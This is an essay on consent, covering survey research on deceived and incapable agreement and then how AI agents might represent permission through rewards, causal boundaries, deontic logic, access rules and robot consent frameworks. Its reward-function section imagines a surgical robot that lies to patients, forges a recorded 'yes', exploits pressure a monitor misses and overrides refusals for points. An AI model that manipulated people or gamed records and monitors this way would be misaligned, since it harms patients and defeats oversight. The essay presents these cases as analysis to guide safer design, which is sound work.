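In the first of five studies, respondents read about people who agreed to something only because somebody had intentionally deceived them. The scenarios covered sex, surgery, police searches, medical research and contracts. For example, one person agreed to sex after a partner falsely claimed not to have HIV, and another signed a sales contract after the seller lied about the product. Across the article's more than two dozen scenarios, large majorities judged that the deceived person had consented, even when a doctor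 had lied to a surgical patient.

Respondents might use "consent" loosely to mean saying yes, and so call a deceived patient's agreement "consent" while still thinking that it gave the doctor no right to operate. Sommers's second study addressed this by comparing deceived agreement with no agreement at all, in a sexual case and a medical one. Respondents saw a moral difference, and thought that a patient who agreed because of a lie had waived something that a patient who never agreed had kept.

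The third study compared deception with coercion, and then with incapacity. Respondents were much more willing to say that threats or incapacity had invalidated the agreement than that deception had, so they were not accepting every yes as consent. Sommers concludes that people see deception as a special case that leaves consent intact.

This is hard to defend as a view about autonomy. A patient whose doctor lies about the dangers of an operation may have less control over what happens to them than a patient who gives in to mild pressure. Sommers also cites the judge Richard Posner's economic argument that the liar should be held responsible because telling the truth takes a potential liar less effort than guarding against lies takes everyone else. A patient, for example, can hardly check every statement a surgeon makes.

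One possible explanation is that respondents blame victims for being fooled. Another is that they consider what the victim wanted at the time, given what the victim knew. A deceived patient may fully want the operation, whereas someone who agrees at gunpoint does not want to agree. Sommers examined both ideas, but her last two studies suggest that what the lie is about also matters.

### Lies about the act itself

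Suppose a surgeon tells a patient that he will repair a tendon in her ankle, but he removes it instead. In another version, he repairs the tendon as promised, but only after falsely telling her that the repair carries no risk of permanent stiffness. In either case, the patient might have agreed only because of the lie. But the first lie is about what the surgeon will do to her, while the second is about a possible consequence.

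In Sommers's fourth study, people judged some lies differently from others. The fifth tested whether this depends on how essential the lie is to the act or on how much it matters to the victim. People's judgements follow an old legal distinction between *fraud in the factum*, a lie about the nature of the activity, and *fraud in the inducement*, a lie about something else that persuades a person to take part. People tend to think that the first kind of lie defeats consent. They are more likely to think that consent survives the second kind, even when the lie is about something the victim cares about deeply.

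This distinction helps explain how a person could be deceived and still consent, though judges, scholars and reformers have often criticised it. The patient in the second version agreed to a tendon repair and got one, while the first patient's consent was also valid, in a way, but was for an operation that never took place. *Not What I Agreed To* develops an account of this kind for sex, distinguishing white lies from secretly removing a condom partly by what the person had agreed to under ordinary conventions of language. On this account, deception raises the same kind of problem about the scope of consent as *Mohr v. Williams*, where the surgeon told no lies but operated on the wrong ear.

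This explanation would be circular if "essential" meant only "whatever people think defeats consent". To avoid this, Sommers needed a measure of what is essential that doesn't mention consent. In *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* (2023), since published as a handbook chapter, she drew on research into how people represent actions and considered two linguistic tests.

The "by" test is whether it sounds right to say that someone did one thing by doing another. In the tendon example, we can say that the surgeon repaired the tendon by stitching it, even if he lied about the risk of stiffness, but not that he repaired it by removing it. So the test could distinguish the two lies, because the surgeon failed to do what the patient had agreed to only in the first version.

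In the "basically doing" test, people judge the gist of an act by saying whether a person who does one thing is basically doing another. Someone might say that a surgeon who removes a tendon is basically treating an ankle or basically maiming the patient, depending on what they think the operation was for.

Sommers found that the "by" test predicts people's judgements of consent and the "basically doing" test does not, perhaps partly because "basically" is a loose word. If the result holds up, what people regard as essential to an act is tied to which acts someone performs by performing which others, the structure that an act tree is supposed to capture. The 2016 finding against moral grammar is a reason for caution, but it concerned whether harms were permissible. People could use the structure of an act to judge what someone agreed to without using it to judge whether the act was right.

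### Foolish decisions by capable people

Demaree-Cotton and Sommers asked whether people think consent requires an autonomous decision, meaning one that is rational and reflects the person's own values, or only the capacity to make one. For example, an adult with this capacity may still agree to surgery on a whim.

For their first study they recruited 450 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and analysed the answers of the 364 who passed the attention checks. Each participant read one of nine stories, which combined three levels of autonomy with three settings: elective surgery, sex after a date, and a police search of a home. In the surgical story, Marvin has ankle pain, and his doctor offers an operation that carries some risks but might cure it completely. Marvin says yes in all three versions:

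- He is able to weigh the options, and does so carefully.
- He is able to weigh the options, but agrees without thinking at all about the risks or what he really wants.
- He is completely incapable of weighing the options, and agrees without thinking about them.

Participants then rated three statements on a seven-point scale: that the doctor had Marvin's permission, that the doctor would be acting without Marvin's consent if he went ahead, and that Marvin's yes "didn't count as consent".

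Participants were less likely to think that Marvin's consent was valid when he lacked the capacity to decide, but not when he had the capacity and did not use it. The second and third versions make a useful minimal pair because Marvin's decision is equally thoughtless in both, and they differ only in whether he could have decided better. The pattern was the same for sex and police searches.

A second study replaced the general description with specific incapacities and found the same result, even when the person's decision was irrational and did not reflect what they really wanted. In a third study, the person's capacity also affected what participants thought other people were entitled or obliged to do about the act, even when the act was morally wrong. The quality of the decision seemed to affect whether the act was wrong, but it did not determine whether the person had given permission.

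Like the courts, ordinary people respect a competent adult's foolish choices. The participants' judgments give little support to Hurtig's argument that an irrational choice cannot be valid consent, or to philosophers who require the decision itself to be rational. But participants knew from the stories whether Marvin could think things through. A doctor has to infer this from a patient's behavior, and a patient who ignores every risk gives some reason to suspect that he can't understand them.

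### Training a system on these judgements

Lay judgement and legal doctrine therefore agree fairly well about threats, incapacity and foolish choices, but disagree about lies that do not concern the nature of the act. Sommers cites a 2003 Arizona decision that held that a patient can sue for battery if a health care provider obtained consent by fraud or misrepresentation. Most of her respondents would say that such a patient consented. In an 1888 New York case, a man persuaded a young woman to board a ship to Panama by promising her work as a governess, when he meant to put her to work in a brothel. The court treated her consent as if she had never given it, although she knew where the ship was going.

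The law is sometimes closer to ordinary judgement. When the Court of Appeal in England quashed the suspended dentist's convictions, it reasoned much as Sommers's respondents do. Juries also use ordinary judgement. At Bill Cosby's second trial for sexual assault, the jurors asked for the legal definition of consent, and the judge told them to decide "what consent means to them".

Developers often train AI systems on people's answers to questions about what is acceptable. Most people may say that a deceived patient consented, and a system trained on those answers could learn to treat agreement obtained by fraud as permission. Collecting more answers would not help, because the pattern isn't random error that averages out. The same system might accept a password that an employee gave to someone posing as a technician, because the employee agreed to hand it over.

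Replacing the respondents with lawyers would bring the labels closer to legal doctrine, but it would not settle which country's doctrine to use or whether that doctrine is right. Sommers warns that a survey can only establish what people think. A better method is to replace the request for a single verdict with separate questions about what the patient agreed to, what the surgeon did, whether he lied, and whether the patient would have refused if told the truth. Developers would then have to choose openly between the Arizona rule and the respondents' own view, which lead to different verdicts on the same answers.

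## Can permission be read off the physical action or its result?

Even a careful record of what a patient agreed to is useless unless it changes what an agent does. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training agents, developers write a *reward function* that assigns a number to each state (a description of the world at one moment) or to each action in a state. The agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

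### Points for a healed body

In a made-up example, a surgical robot earns 10 points if the patient ends up healthy and 0 if the patient stays ill. One patient hears an honest explanation, agrees to an appendix operation and recovers. The robot operates on a second patient without asking, and she recovers just as well. Both end up with a small scar and no appendix, so the robot scores 10 each time. If the time spent asking lowers the score by even one point, the robot scores higher by never asking.

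The designers could try subtracting 20 points for every cut, or subtracting 20 only when there is no "yes" on record.

| History | Points for a healed body only | Minus 20 for every cut | Minus 20 for a cut with no recorded "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient agrees freely, robot operates | 10 | −10 | 10 |
| Robot operates without asking | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| Patient agrees under pressure, robot operates | 10 | −10 | 10 |
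| Patient refuses, robot does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty for every cut stops the robot from performing any surgery. With a penalty of only 5, every operation would score 5 and the robot would perform them all. Any flat penalty lowers every operation's score by the same amount, so it cannot make the robot prefer the permitted ones.

The recorded "yes" works better because it distinguishes a patient who agreed from one nobody asked. But it gives the robot a reason to pressure patients. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for each "yes", and 60% of patients agree after an honest explanation, while 95% agree if the robot falsely tells them that they will die by morning. The robot would average 6 points per patient by being honest and 9.5 by lying. If it could write "yes" in the record itself, it would earn 10 every time.

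The designers could add a monitor and subtract 20 points whenever it catches the robot lying. If *q* is the chance that the monitor catches a lie, lying earns 9.5 − 20*q*, which is less than 6 once *q* is above 0.175. But trial and error will lead the robot to whichever kinds of pressure the monitor misses, and for those *q* is close to zero.

So the reward has to depend on how the "yes" came about. Even a detailed description of the final state that includes the patient's memory of the conversation may not show this, because a patient who never discovers the lie may remember it much as she would have remembered the truth. Memories and forms are evidential facts in Hohfeld's sense, and the robot can influence them.

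### What a reward can express

A reward function is *Markov* if it depends only on the current state and action (and perhaps the next state). *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three kinds of task that such a function might capture: a set of acceptable ways of behaving, a ranking of ways of behaving, and a ranking of histories. For each kind, the paper proves that some combinations of task and environment have no Markov reward function that fits.

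One example from Abel and colleagues is an agent on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the state records only the agent's position, no Markov reward makes the four acceptable behaviours better than all the others. Abel and colleagues also sampled random sets of acceptable behaviours in small environments, and under nearly all the conditions they tried, they found some sets that no Markov reward could express.

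The surgical robot has the same problem if the state in the operating theatre leaves out what the patient said earlier. Let *y* and *n* be the rewards when the patient says yes or no, and let *c* and *w* be the later rewards for cutting and waiting. The four possible histories score *y* + *c*, *y* + *w*, *n* + *c* and *n* + *w*. Cutting scores higher than waiting after a "yes" only if *c* is greater than *w*, and waiting scores higher after a "no" only if *w* is greater than *c*, so no choice of rewards can satisfy both conditions.

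If the state includes the patient's answer, a Markov reward can penalize cutting without a recorded "yes". The theorem therefore explains why an agent needs to remember consent, but it doesn't show that rewards can't handle consent.

A standard way to add the memory is a *reward machine*, which keeps track of the stage a task has reached. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must visit a coffee machine and then an office. The agent earns a reward in the office only if it has already been to the coffee machine, which its position doesn't reveal. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that tracking the stage supplies enough memory to turn a history-dependent reward back into a Markov one. A reward machine for surgery might have the stages "not agreed", "agreed" and "withdrawn", and reward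 the operation only in the second, but it would still need a signal that the patient has agreed.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) reviews a 2023 result by Bowling and colleagues about agents that receive only a stream of observations and may act on their whole history. For such agents, Markov rewards can represent a preference between ways of behaving exactly when the preference satisfies the four classical axioms of expected utility and a fifth axiom about timing. The limit to observations matters more for consent than the axioms do, because a robot observes a patient's words, gestures and signatures but never their willingness. A reward based on its observations can therefore reward only the appearance of consent.

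Two results in Skalse and Abate (2024), *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, apply more directly to surgery, and the first concerns priorities. Suppose the designers want the robot to avoid operating without consent above all, and only then to heal as many patients as possible. Skalse and Abate prove that, apart from degenerate cases, no single Markov reward ranks all behaviours in this order, because a single reward can only combine two goals as a weighted sum. With the penalty of 20, a robot that earned 100 points for saving a life would gain 80 by giving Georgette Malette the blood her card refused. In a known environment, designers can raise the penalty until the highest-scoring behaviour is the one they want. But robots seldom learn the best behaviour, and among imperfect ones, overriding a few refusals to save more lives may still score higher.

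The second result concerns tasks that depend on what is possible as well as on what occurs, which Skalse and Abate call *modal*. An example is the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its starting point. Whether a patient agreed voluntarily also seems to be modal. Suppose one hospital sends patients home if they say no, and another operates on them anyway. A patient in either might say yes in the same words, but only the patient in the first could have refused. Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward can match a modal task in any one known environment, but that no ordinary reward matches it in every environment unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible. Designers who had studied the first hospital could therefore write a reward that worked there but failed in the second.

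### Taking away the motive for pressure

Designers could remove an agent's incentive to pressure people instead of trying to detect every kind of pressure. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* for what they call *delicate* parts of the world, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. People's political beliefs are one example, and a patient's willingness to have an operation looks like another.

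In their simplest test, an agent has to fetch an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person blocks it, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10 points. Farquhar and his colleagues instead scored each action as if the person had stayed put. The short path then earned 0 points, so the agent took the long one.

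The method would score each of the surgical robot's conversations as if the patient had given the answer she would have given after a neutral explanation. The lie would then earn the same 6 points as the truth. The designers must estimate what she would have said in a conversation that never took place, and Farquhar and colleagues show that experiments alone cannot supply such estimates over more than one step. If the designers use the hospital's usual explanation as the neutral one, and it is already misleading, the robot will treat misled agreement as normal.

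The agent's mistakes create another difficulty. In a version of the test where the agent sometimes acted at random, it occasionally pushed the person by accident and then took the short path because the way was now clear. The researchers regard this as sensible flexibility, and it may be when only ice cream is at stake. But a robot that accidentally frightened a patient into agreeing to an operation, and then operated, would be acting on invalid consent. Removing the motive for pressure makes invalid consent less common, but the robot would still have to check how the patient came to agree.

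### A boundary around the person

Some AI safety researchers have tried to define intrusion on a person purely in terms of cause and effect, so that a rule against it would not need a reward for valid consent. In this work, a *boundary* is the interface between a person and the world, defined by which causal influences cross it. Andrew Critch gave the main mathematical definition in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022).

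Critch divides the complete state of the world at each moment into four parts:

- the *viscera*, V, which are the inside of the living system, such as a patient's organs and thoughts
- the *active boundary*, A, which the inside mainly controls, such as speech and movement
- the *passive boundary*, P, which the outside mainly controls, such as what reaches the eyes and ears
- the *environment*, E, which is everything else

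A and P together should form a *Markov blanket*, meaning that the inside and the outside affect each other only through them. Critch calls the blanket "directed" because influence goes in through P and out through A. Real boundaries leak, so he measures the leaks with conditional mutual information, the amount that one thing tells an observer about another when the observer already knows a third:

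- *infiltration* = what E now tells about V and A a moment later, given V, A and P now
- *exfiltration* = what V now tells about P and E a moment later, given A, P and E now

He then combines the values over time, for example by taking the average or the maximum. When both are zero, the boundary is perfect. A surgeon's question causes no infiltration, because it reaches the patient through her ears. If the model treats the senses as the only way in, the surgeon's scalpel and the attacker's knife cause equal infiltration, because what happens to her organs depends on where the blade is.

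David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known as davidad, hoped to build safety rules on this definition. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), he says his goal is to "formalise injunctions against doing harm, disrespecting autonomy", and perhaps also against excluding people from cooperation. His larger plan was to confine a very powerful AI and use only those of its plans that provably met safety criteria, including respect for human boundaries. Nobody would first have to write down everything people value, but the rules would cover little of what happens inside the boundary. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) quotes an explanation of the plan, according to which it would probably not stop people from dying of cancer, because a tumour grows inside the blanket.

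### The surgery objection

In a forum discussion of the proposal, one participant agreed that penalising boundary violations would probably keep an AI from stabbing people, but said it might also interfere with vaccination and plastic surgery. Someone replied that some notion of consent could solve this. In Davidad's own example of the problem, a patient agrees to have a tumour cut out, but an "overzealous boundary-protector" stops the blade at the skin.

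The objection may seem to rest on too crude a picture, in which the boundary is the skin. Davidad rejected that picture in a comment on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, explaining that a boundary divides a causal model of the world, not physical space. An action pierces the boundary if it makes the model's predictions about the person worse, relative to those of a model that allows influences to cross, than they would otherwise have been. So walling someone up in their house with concrete probably counts as piercing, though nothing touches them, because in the model people can walk out into the street. Destroying someone's food supply almost certainly doesn't count, and he would cover that with separate goals, such as providing food and clean water.

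Davidad's version also fixes a weakness in Critch's measure. Mutual information measures how much one thing varies with another, not how much damage it does. If a model treated an attack as certain in every detail, an observer would learn nothing new from the position of the knife, and the infiltration would be zero. Davidad's version measures what the attack changed, which seems closer to what people mean by a violation.

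But it doesn't separate surgery from stabbing, because an ordinary model of a person's insides fails equally badly in both cases. The designers could add "an operation that the patient has agreed to" to the model's normal inputs, and then surgery would pierce nothing, but they would first have to decide for themselves what counts as agreeing.

### Does the definition supply consent?

Critch comes closest to supplying it when he discusses boundary crossings that are not violations. He imagines two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their boundaries to exchange DNA. Each has a *decision rule*, which describes how its inside and its actions respond to what it perceives. If Alex lets Bailey's decision rule keep working, and Bailey opens up as a result, the exchange doesn't violate Bailey's boundary.

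This proposal rightly requires the decision to come from the organism whose boundary it is, much as only the patient can waive her claim not to be cut. But it permits too much. When the robot lies to a patient about dying by morning, she hears the lie, weighs it, and says yes. Her decision rule is working normally. A commenter on the membranes post made a similar point about viruses, which often get into a cell because the cell lets them in, as it does nutrients. The commenter could not see how to tell the two apart without mentioning preferences, which the proposal was meant to avoid. Davidad himself considers persuasion a weak point. He says that exploiting a person's existing tendencies is not a boundary violation, and that other criteria are needed against psychological harm.

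The rule is also too narrow, because it describes what an organism does from moment to moment, while consent to surgery covers a later event. Anna Mohr agreed to surgery on her right ear while she was awake. Once she was under the anaesthetic, her decision rule produced no decision about either ear. To tell the permitted operation from the forbidden one, the definition would need to include a record of what she had agreed to and some account of how far that agreement extended.

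The measures of infiltration and exfiltration can't provide that account because they are based on mutual information, which depends on how strongly things are related and not on what they mean. If "yes" and "no" swapped meanings throughout a language, the measures would keep the same values even though every consent would become a refusal.

The definition therefore presupposes consent. Davidad more or less accepts this, since he says that the tumour case requires what Critch calls "boundary protocols" and that he doesn't see how to fill in their mathematical details. A commenter on the compilation gives surgery as a case where crossing a boundary is ethical, and a reply says there is no conflict if the patient has consented. The reply adds that consent does not always cancel a violation, which is also the position in English law, but it gives no rule for when it does.

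A harsher critic of the membranes post argues that under any precise definition, either there will be easy ways to hurt people without piercing the membrane, or people will pierce each other's membranes all day. In the second case, the critic says, the proposal becomes a theory of implied consent and the membrane adds nothing. Goff's exception for the contact of daily life avoids this difficulty, but it depends on social custom, which is not among Critch's four variables.

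Rejecting the whole idea seems too quick. An agent could still use a boundary to recognize when it needs permission, even if the boundary doesn't show whether permission was given. An agent that stopped to check for consent before crossing into someone's body, home or computer would be safer than one that didn't notice the boundary. Mikhail similarly separates noticing a harmful contact from noticing that it was permitted.

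### Work since 2024

Research since then has concentrated on finding boundaries. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) uses nearly the same four-way division, into external, sensory, active and internal processes. *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (2025) considers how to find agents in raw data by looking for Markov blankets. It acknowledges that all real boundaries leak and that agents move, so no fixed set of variables can mark out an agent. Better methods of this kind would help a machine recognise that there is a patient on the table, but not what the patient had agreed to.

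Davidad directs Safeguarded AI, a programme at the British government research funder ARIA. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so the programme would stop funding specialised AI systems and build a broader set of tools for mathematical proof and auditing. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between systems such as power grids. A firewall is one of Critch's examples of a boundary. It is an easier case than a person because its owner can write down in advance what may pass. A proof can then show that the firewall follows these rules, but not that the owner chose the right ones.

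## What must a machine-readable permission contain?

A firewall's owner can specify in advance what traffic may pass. To do the same for surgery, someone would have to write the patient's consent in a form that a machine can check before the operation starts. Logicians and computer scientists have several notations that could express parts of that consent, though they designed most of them for contracts, auctions or medical records.

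### Permissions as exceptions

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, writes O*a* for "*a* is obligatory" and P*a* for "*a* is permitted". Logicians long defined P*a* as ¬O¬*a*, meaning that there is no obligation not to do *a*. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) points out that this definition fits badly with a sign reading "Authorised personnel only", which makes an exception to a ban. The paper separates *weak permission*, where no rule forbids an action, from *strong permission*, where a rule explicitly allows it.

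They write norms as defeasible rules, whose conclusions hold unless contrary evidence defeats them. One of their examples is an Australian law that forbids credit activities without a licence. It becomes a ban, a permission for licence holders, and a statement that the permission takes priority. Surgery can have the same form:

- r1: ⇒O ¬Cut
- r2: Surgeon, Consent, Treatment ⇒P Cut
- r2 > r1

Rule r1 has no conditions to the left of its arrow, so the ban applies by default. Rule r2 permits a surgeon to cut when giving treatment with consent, and the last line makes r2 override r1. The time a computer needs to work out what the rules imply grows only in proportion to the size of the rulebook, so a hospital could use a long one.

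Weak permission is dangerous here. Suppose a hospital's rules require doctors to transfuse dying patients and to withhold blood from patients who have refused it, but nobody has ranked the two rules. When both apply, the logic derives neither obligation, so transfusing and not transfusing are both weakly permitted. The doctor then has permission to override Georgette Malette's card only because nobody ranked the rules. An agent that could seriously harm someone should therefore look for a strong permission.

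Governatori and colleagues also have a symbol, ⊗, for what someone must do after breaking a rule. A customer who must "pay within 7 days ⊗ pay 5% interest" and pays late with interest still complies with the contract, though to a lower degree. This suits invoices, but under "do not cut without consent ⊗ pay damages", a surgeon who committed battery and paid damages would count as partly compliant.

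The larger gap is that "Consent" in r2 is a single true-or-false term. The rule specifies the effect of consent but not how a machine would establish whether it was given.

### When a signature counts as consent

In 1996 Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot introduced a logical connective for acts that have a special effect within an institution. They wrote A ⇒s B for "A counts as B in institution s". At an auction, raising a hand counts as making a bid. In a hospital, the equivalent rule might be:

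SignsForm, HasCapacity ⇒hospital Consents

The link between an action and what it counts as has to be defeasible. In an example from Governatori and Rotolo's *A Defeasible Logic of Institutional Agency*, raising a hand does not count as a bid if the person is also scratching their head. Similarly, a signature would not count as consent if the surgeon had lied about which operation it was for. The paper separates rules about what an action counts as from "results-in" rules, which cover what an action brings about. Cutting results in a wound under any institution's rules, but a signature may count as consent in one place and not in another. In Indiana, a signature on a general surgical form might once have counted as consent to a student's pelvic examination, but the law there now normally requires a separate document.

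Counts-as rules can also depend on who acts. *A dynamic logic of institutional actions*, by Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, adds a way to state that an agent plays a given role, and distinguishes what an action causes from what it counts as. For example, an impostor can cause the same wound as a surgeon, but the impostor's cut would not count as an operation.

If Hurd and Alexander are right that consent is a state of mind, a signature is only evidence of it. A counts-as rule treats the signature as consent, which changes the surgeon's duties. Institutions need some such rule because nobody can inspect a patient's mind before surgery. But the rule is only as good as its list of exceptions. The rule above has no exception for coercion, so a robot could satisfy it by frightening patients into signing.

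### Access control

Computer systems already check permissions constantly, usually by role or by attribute. Under role-based access control, an administrator attaches permissions to roles and gives people the roles:

permit(surgeon, operate)

Attribute-based access control compares facts about the person, the request and the circumstances:

permit operate if role = surgeon AND consent.procedure = request.procedure AND consent.side = request.side AND now < consent.expiry

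The role rule would have let Cornelius Williams operate on either of Anna Mohr's ears. The attribute rule would have blocked the operation he performed, because the value for "side" didn't match the ear she had consented to. Attributes can cover most of what a consent form contains, and software can compare them quickly, but somebody has to enter them correctly. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) adds that both methods evaluate each request in isolation, without considering the agent's earlier actions.

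### Testing a purpose

American health privacy rules let hospital employees use medical information only for certain purposes, such as treatment. An access log shows who opened a record but not why. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) proposes defining purpose through planning. Roughly, an action is for a purpose if it belongs to a plan that serves that purpose as well as possible.

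*The Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* describes a test for auditors that compares two sets of plans. One contains the plans that would achieve an allowed purpose, and the other contains the plans that could have produced what the employee did. If no plan is in both sets, the employee broke the policy.

The same test applies to removing an appendix, with made-up scores for the patient's health. If the appendix is healthy, leaving it alone scores 10 and removing it scores 9, so no plan aimed at health includes the operation. A surgeon who knows the appendix is healthy and operates anyway must have another purpose. If the appendix is inflamed, leaving it scores 2 and removing it scores 9, so a surgeon who cares about the patient and one who cares only about the fee will both operate. Because the auditor can't tell these two surgeons apart, the test can rule out a permitted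 purpose but never confirm one.

That would catch much of what Ian Paterson did, but the auditor also needs to know what the surgeon knew. An honest surgeon misled by a faulty scan would also remove a healthy appendix, and the plan would be good given the scan.

### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of the setting it comes from. Five parameters describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes. When Williams called in Dr. Davis, one flow was roughly:

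(Williams, Davis, Mohr, diagnosis of the left ear, in confidence for her care)

If the recipient had been Mohr's employer, the flow would have broken the norms of medicine, even with the other four parameters unchanged. Transmission principles include confidentiality and legal compulsion as well as consent, so the theory can explain why doctors may discuss a patient with each other without asking her each time.

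According to *Privacy through Accountability*, researchers used a logic based on the theory of contextual integrity to write out all of the American health privacy rule and a financial privacy law. Their algorithm checks an organisation's logs against such laws. It checks some conditions automatically, such as those about time, and lists the rest, such as those about purposes and beliefs, for someone to check by other means.

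The five parameters have no place for a body part or a standard of care, because they describe flows of information and a surgical cut is not one. They can, however, describe how a permission or refusal is passed on. Mary Schloendorff told a nurse and the doctor who gave her the gas that she refused an operation, and a hospital could have a norm requiring staff to pass such information on to the surgeon. The theory also suits AI agents that mostly send messages and share files.

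### Robots that look for consent

*When Exceptions Are the Norm* (Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz, 2019) proposes building the legal kinds of consent into robots. It uses five, taken from or alongside tort law: actual, apparent, presumed, constructive and reluctant consent. Consent is presumed when the robot knows that the person has not agreed but reasonably believes that they would, as when it pushes a child out of the way of a car. Constructive consent applies even over the person's objection, as when a police officer makes a driver wait at the scene of an accident. Reluctant consent is unenthusiastic, like that of a taxi passenger who says nothing when the driver takes a route that brings back a trauma.

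Calling all five "consent" can obscure a refusal. The driver at the accident plainly refused, but a robot might record only constructive consent. The Ontario judges avoided a similar fiction by explaining emergency treatment by necessity. A robot's records should likewise show that the person objected and, separately, why the robot was allowed to proceed.

Sarathy and colleagues' account of cues is more useful for designing a permission. A person may grant consent, deny it, withdraw it, attach a condition to it or put off the decision. A diner who covers a wine glass and says "not yet" is putting off the decision, so the waiter should come back later. The robot also has to work out what a cue refers to. A restaurant guest who holds out his arms when the head waiter asks "May I?" has agreed to let the waiter take his coat, but not to be searched.

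They suggest giving the robot rules that link each such cue to a behaviour, and a mechanism that can interrupt even its automatic movements when consent changes. The robot would also need to know about ownership, roles and people's capacity to consent. In one example, a cleaner in a hospital room may throw out empty food containers but not the greeting cards beside them. They proposed this as a research programme and did not build the robot.

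Progress since then has been mostly conceptual. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) still found a lack of work that deals with informed consent to social robots comprehensively. Haklidir (2026), in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, considers what happens when one robot passes a task to another, and proposes a permission with six parts:

C = ⟨H, A, S, T, E, P⟩

H is the person consenting, A the authorised types of action, S the places or body regions, T the period of validity, E the exclusions, and P whether a robot may delegate the task. P defaults to "no".

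Haklidir also proposes a risk score between 0 and 1, a weighted sum of how irreversible the action is, how long ago the person consented, how many robots the task has passed through and how vague the consent was. In the worked example, a patient agrees to "daily care assistance" from a nursing robot, and three hours later a bedside robot two steps down the chain is about to give her medicine by mouth. Irreversibility adds 0.24 to the score, the delay 0.075, the length of the chain 0.12 and the vagueness of her consent 0.06. The total of 0.495 exceeds the threshold of 0.45, so the system asks the patient again. But without the delay, the score would be only 0.42, and on the score alone the robot could give her medicine she had never agreed to. Haklidir's system also checks the action against A, and that check should decide whether the robot may act, because acting sooner doesn't change what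 the patient consented to.

For irreversible actions, which in Haklidir's examples include surgical incisions, the system ignores the score and requires fresh consent from a person. An anaesthetised patient cannot give fresh consent, so a surgical version would have to rely on what she said beforehand. C also has no field for emergencies.

### Three cases, ten fields

A fuller permission could have fields for the act, body part, actor, role, purpose, standard, conditions, expiry, withdrawal and emergency override. The table fills them in for three of the earlier cases, as far as the facts allow.

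| Field | Mohr | Parents in *Alazawi* | Werth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Remove polyp and diseased bones | Circumcise | Scrape lining of womb; no blood transfusion |
| Body part | Right ear | Foreskin | Womb |
| Actor | Cornelius Williams | Mohammad Alazawi | Cheryl Parsons and her colleagues |
| Role | Ear specialist | Doctor | Doctors |
| Purpose | Treat disease | Religious observance | Stop bleeding |
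| Standard | Careful ear specialist | At least a competent and careful non-medical circumciser | Careful doctor |
| Conditions | Perhaps that Dr. Davis attends | None known | Unclear whether "no blood" holds if she would otherwise die |
| Expiry | End of operation | End of procedure | End of operation; disputed for the refusal |
| Withdrawal | By Mohr, while awake | By the parents | By Werth, while awake |
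| Emergency override | Serious danger that cannot wait | Serious danger that cannot wait | Danger to life, unless a valid refusal covers it |

The permission covers an act if the act matches every field up to and including expiry and nobody has withdrawn consent. Otherwise, only the emergency override can make the act lawful. The result of each comparison may also be "unknown".

In Mohr's case, the body part determines whether the operation was permitted. Williams was the right actor in the right role with a proper purpose, but he operated on the left ear, which Mohr's consent did not cover. Only the override could still have permitted the operation, and the judges noted in 1906 that he had seen an obstruction in that ear nearly three weeks earlier and done nothing.

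In Alazawi's case, the outcome under Route one depends on role. The parents agreed to a doctor and he wasn't one, so the permission does not need a separate field for fraud. But the record must include what the parents relied on, because a form with only his name on it would have matched. Under Route two, the role becomes "non-medical circumciser", which the law allows, so the outcome depends on the standard. The Court of Appeal thought nobody competent and careful in that role would have injected the anaesthetic.

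The transfusion given to Cindy Werth fails at the act, since she had refused blood, so everything depends on the override. In the notation of defeasible rules, the dispute between the Michigan and Ontario courts is about the conditions of r4:

- r3: Dying, Unconscious ⇒P Transfuse
- r4 in Ontario: Refusal ⇒O ¬Transfuse
- r4 in Michigan: Refusal, Informed, Contemporaneous ⇒O ¬Transfuse
- r4 > r3

The Michigan version of r4 can never apply to an unconscious patient, because "contemporaneous" is always false. The Ontario version applies if the refusal covers the danger. Malette's card clearly did, but it was unclear whether Werth's refusal did. So two machines with identical records of what a patient said could reach opposite decisions, depending on which court's rule a programmer, not the patient, had put in the override.

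The cases also show that the list needs more fields. The boys did not consent to their circumcisions, so the record must name who gave permission and what entitled them to give it. It also needs evidence that this person had capacity, was informed and chose freely. Even a complete record may have no legal effect. The tattooist would still have committed a crime by removing his customer's ear if the customer had completed all ten fields. A machine therefore has to check the act against the law as well as the permission.

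The standard has no notation of its own, and no single notation covers everything a permission must contain. Attributes can represent the body part, actor, role and expiry. Counts-as rules can govern how a signature or a card in a purse creates the record, and ranked rules can express the override. Planning provides a partial test of purpose.

None of the three cases depended on withdrawal, but it may be the hardest field to implement when several agents share a task. A patient with one surgeon only has to say "stop", whereas in a chain of agents the message has to reach each agent before it acts. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that if a user withdraws consent partway through a task, another agent may continue as if the consent still held, and other services may already have stored the user's data. Haklidir's framework does not yet model withdrawal.

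### Permitted steps, forbidden result

Suppose a patient's chart allows any nurse to give one dose of a painkiller on request, and four nurses each give one within an hour. The chart permits each dose, but the four together poison the patient.

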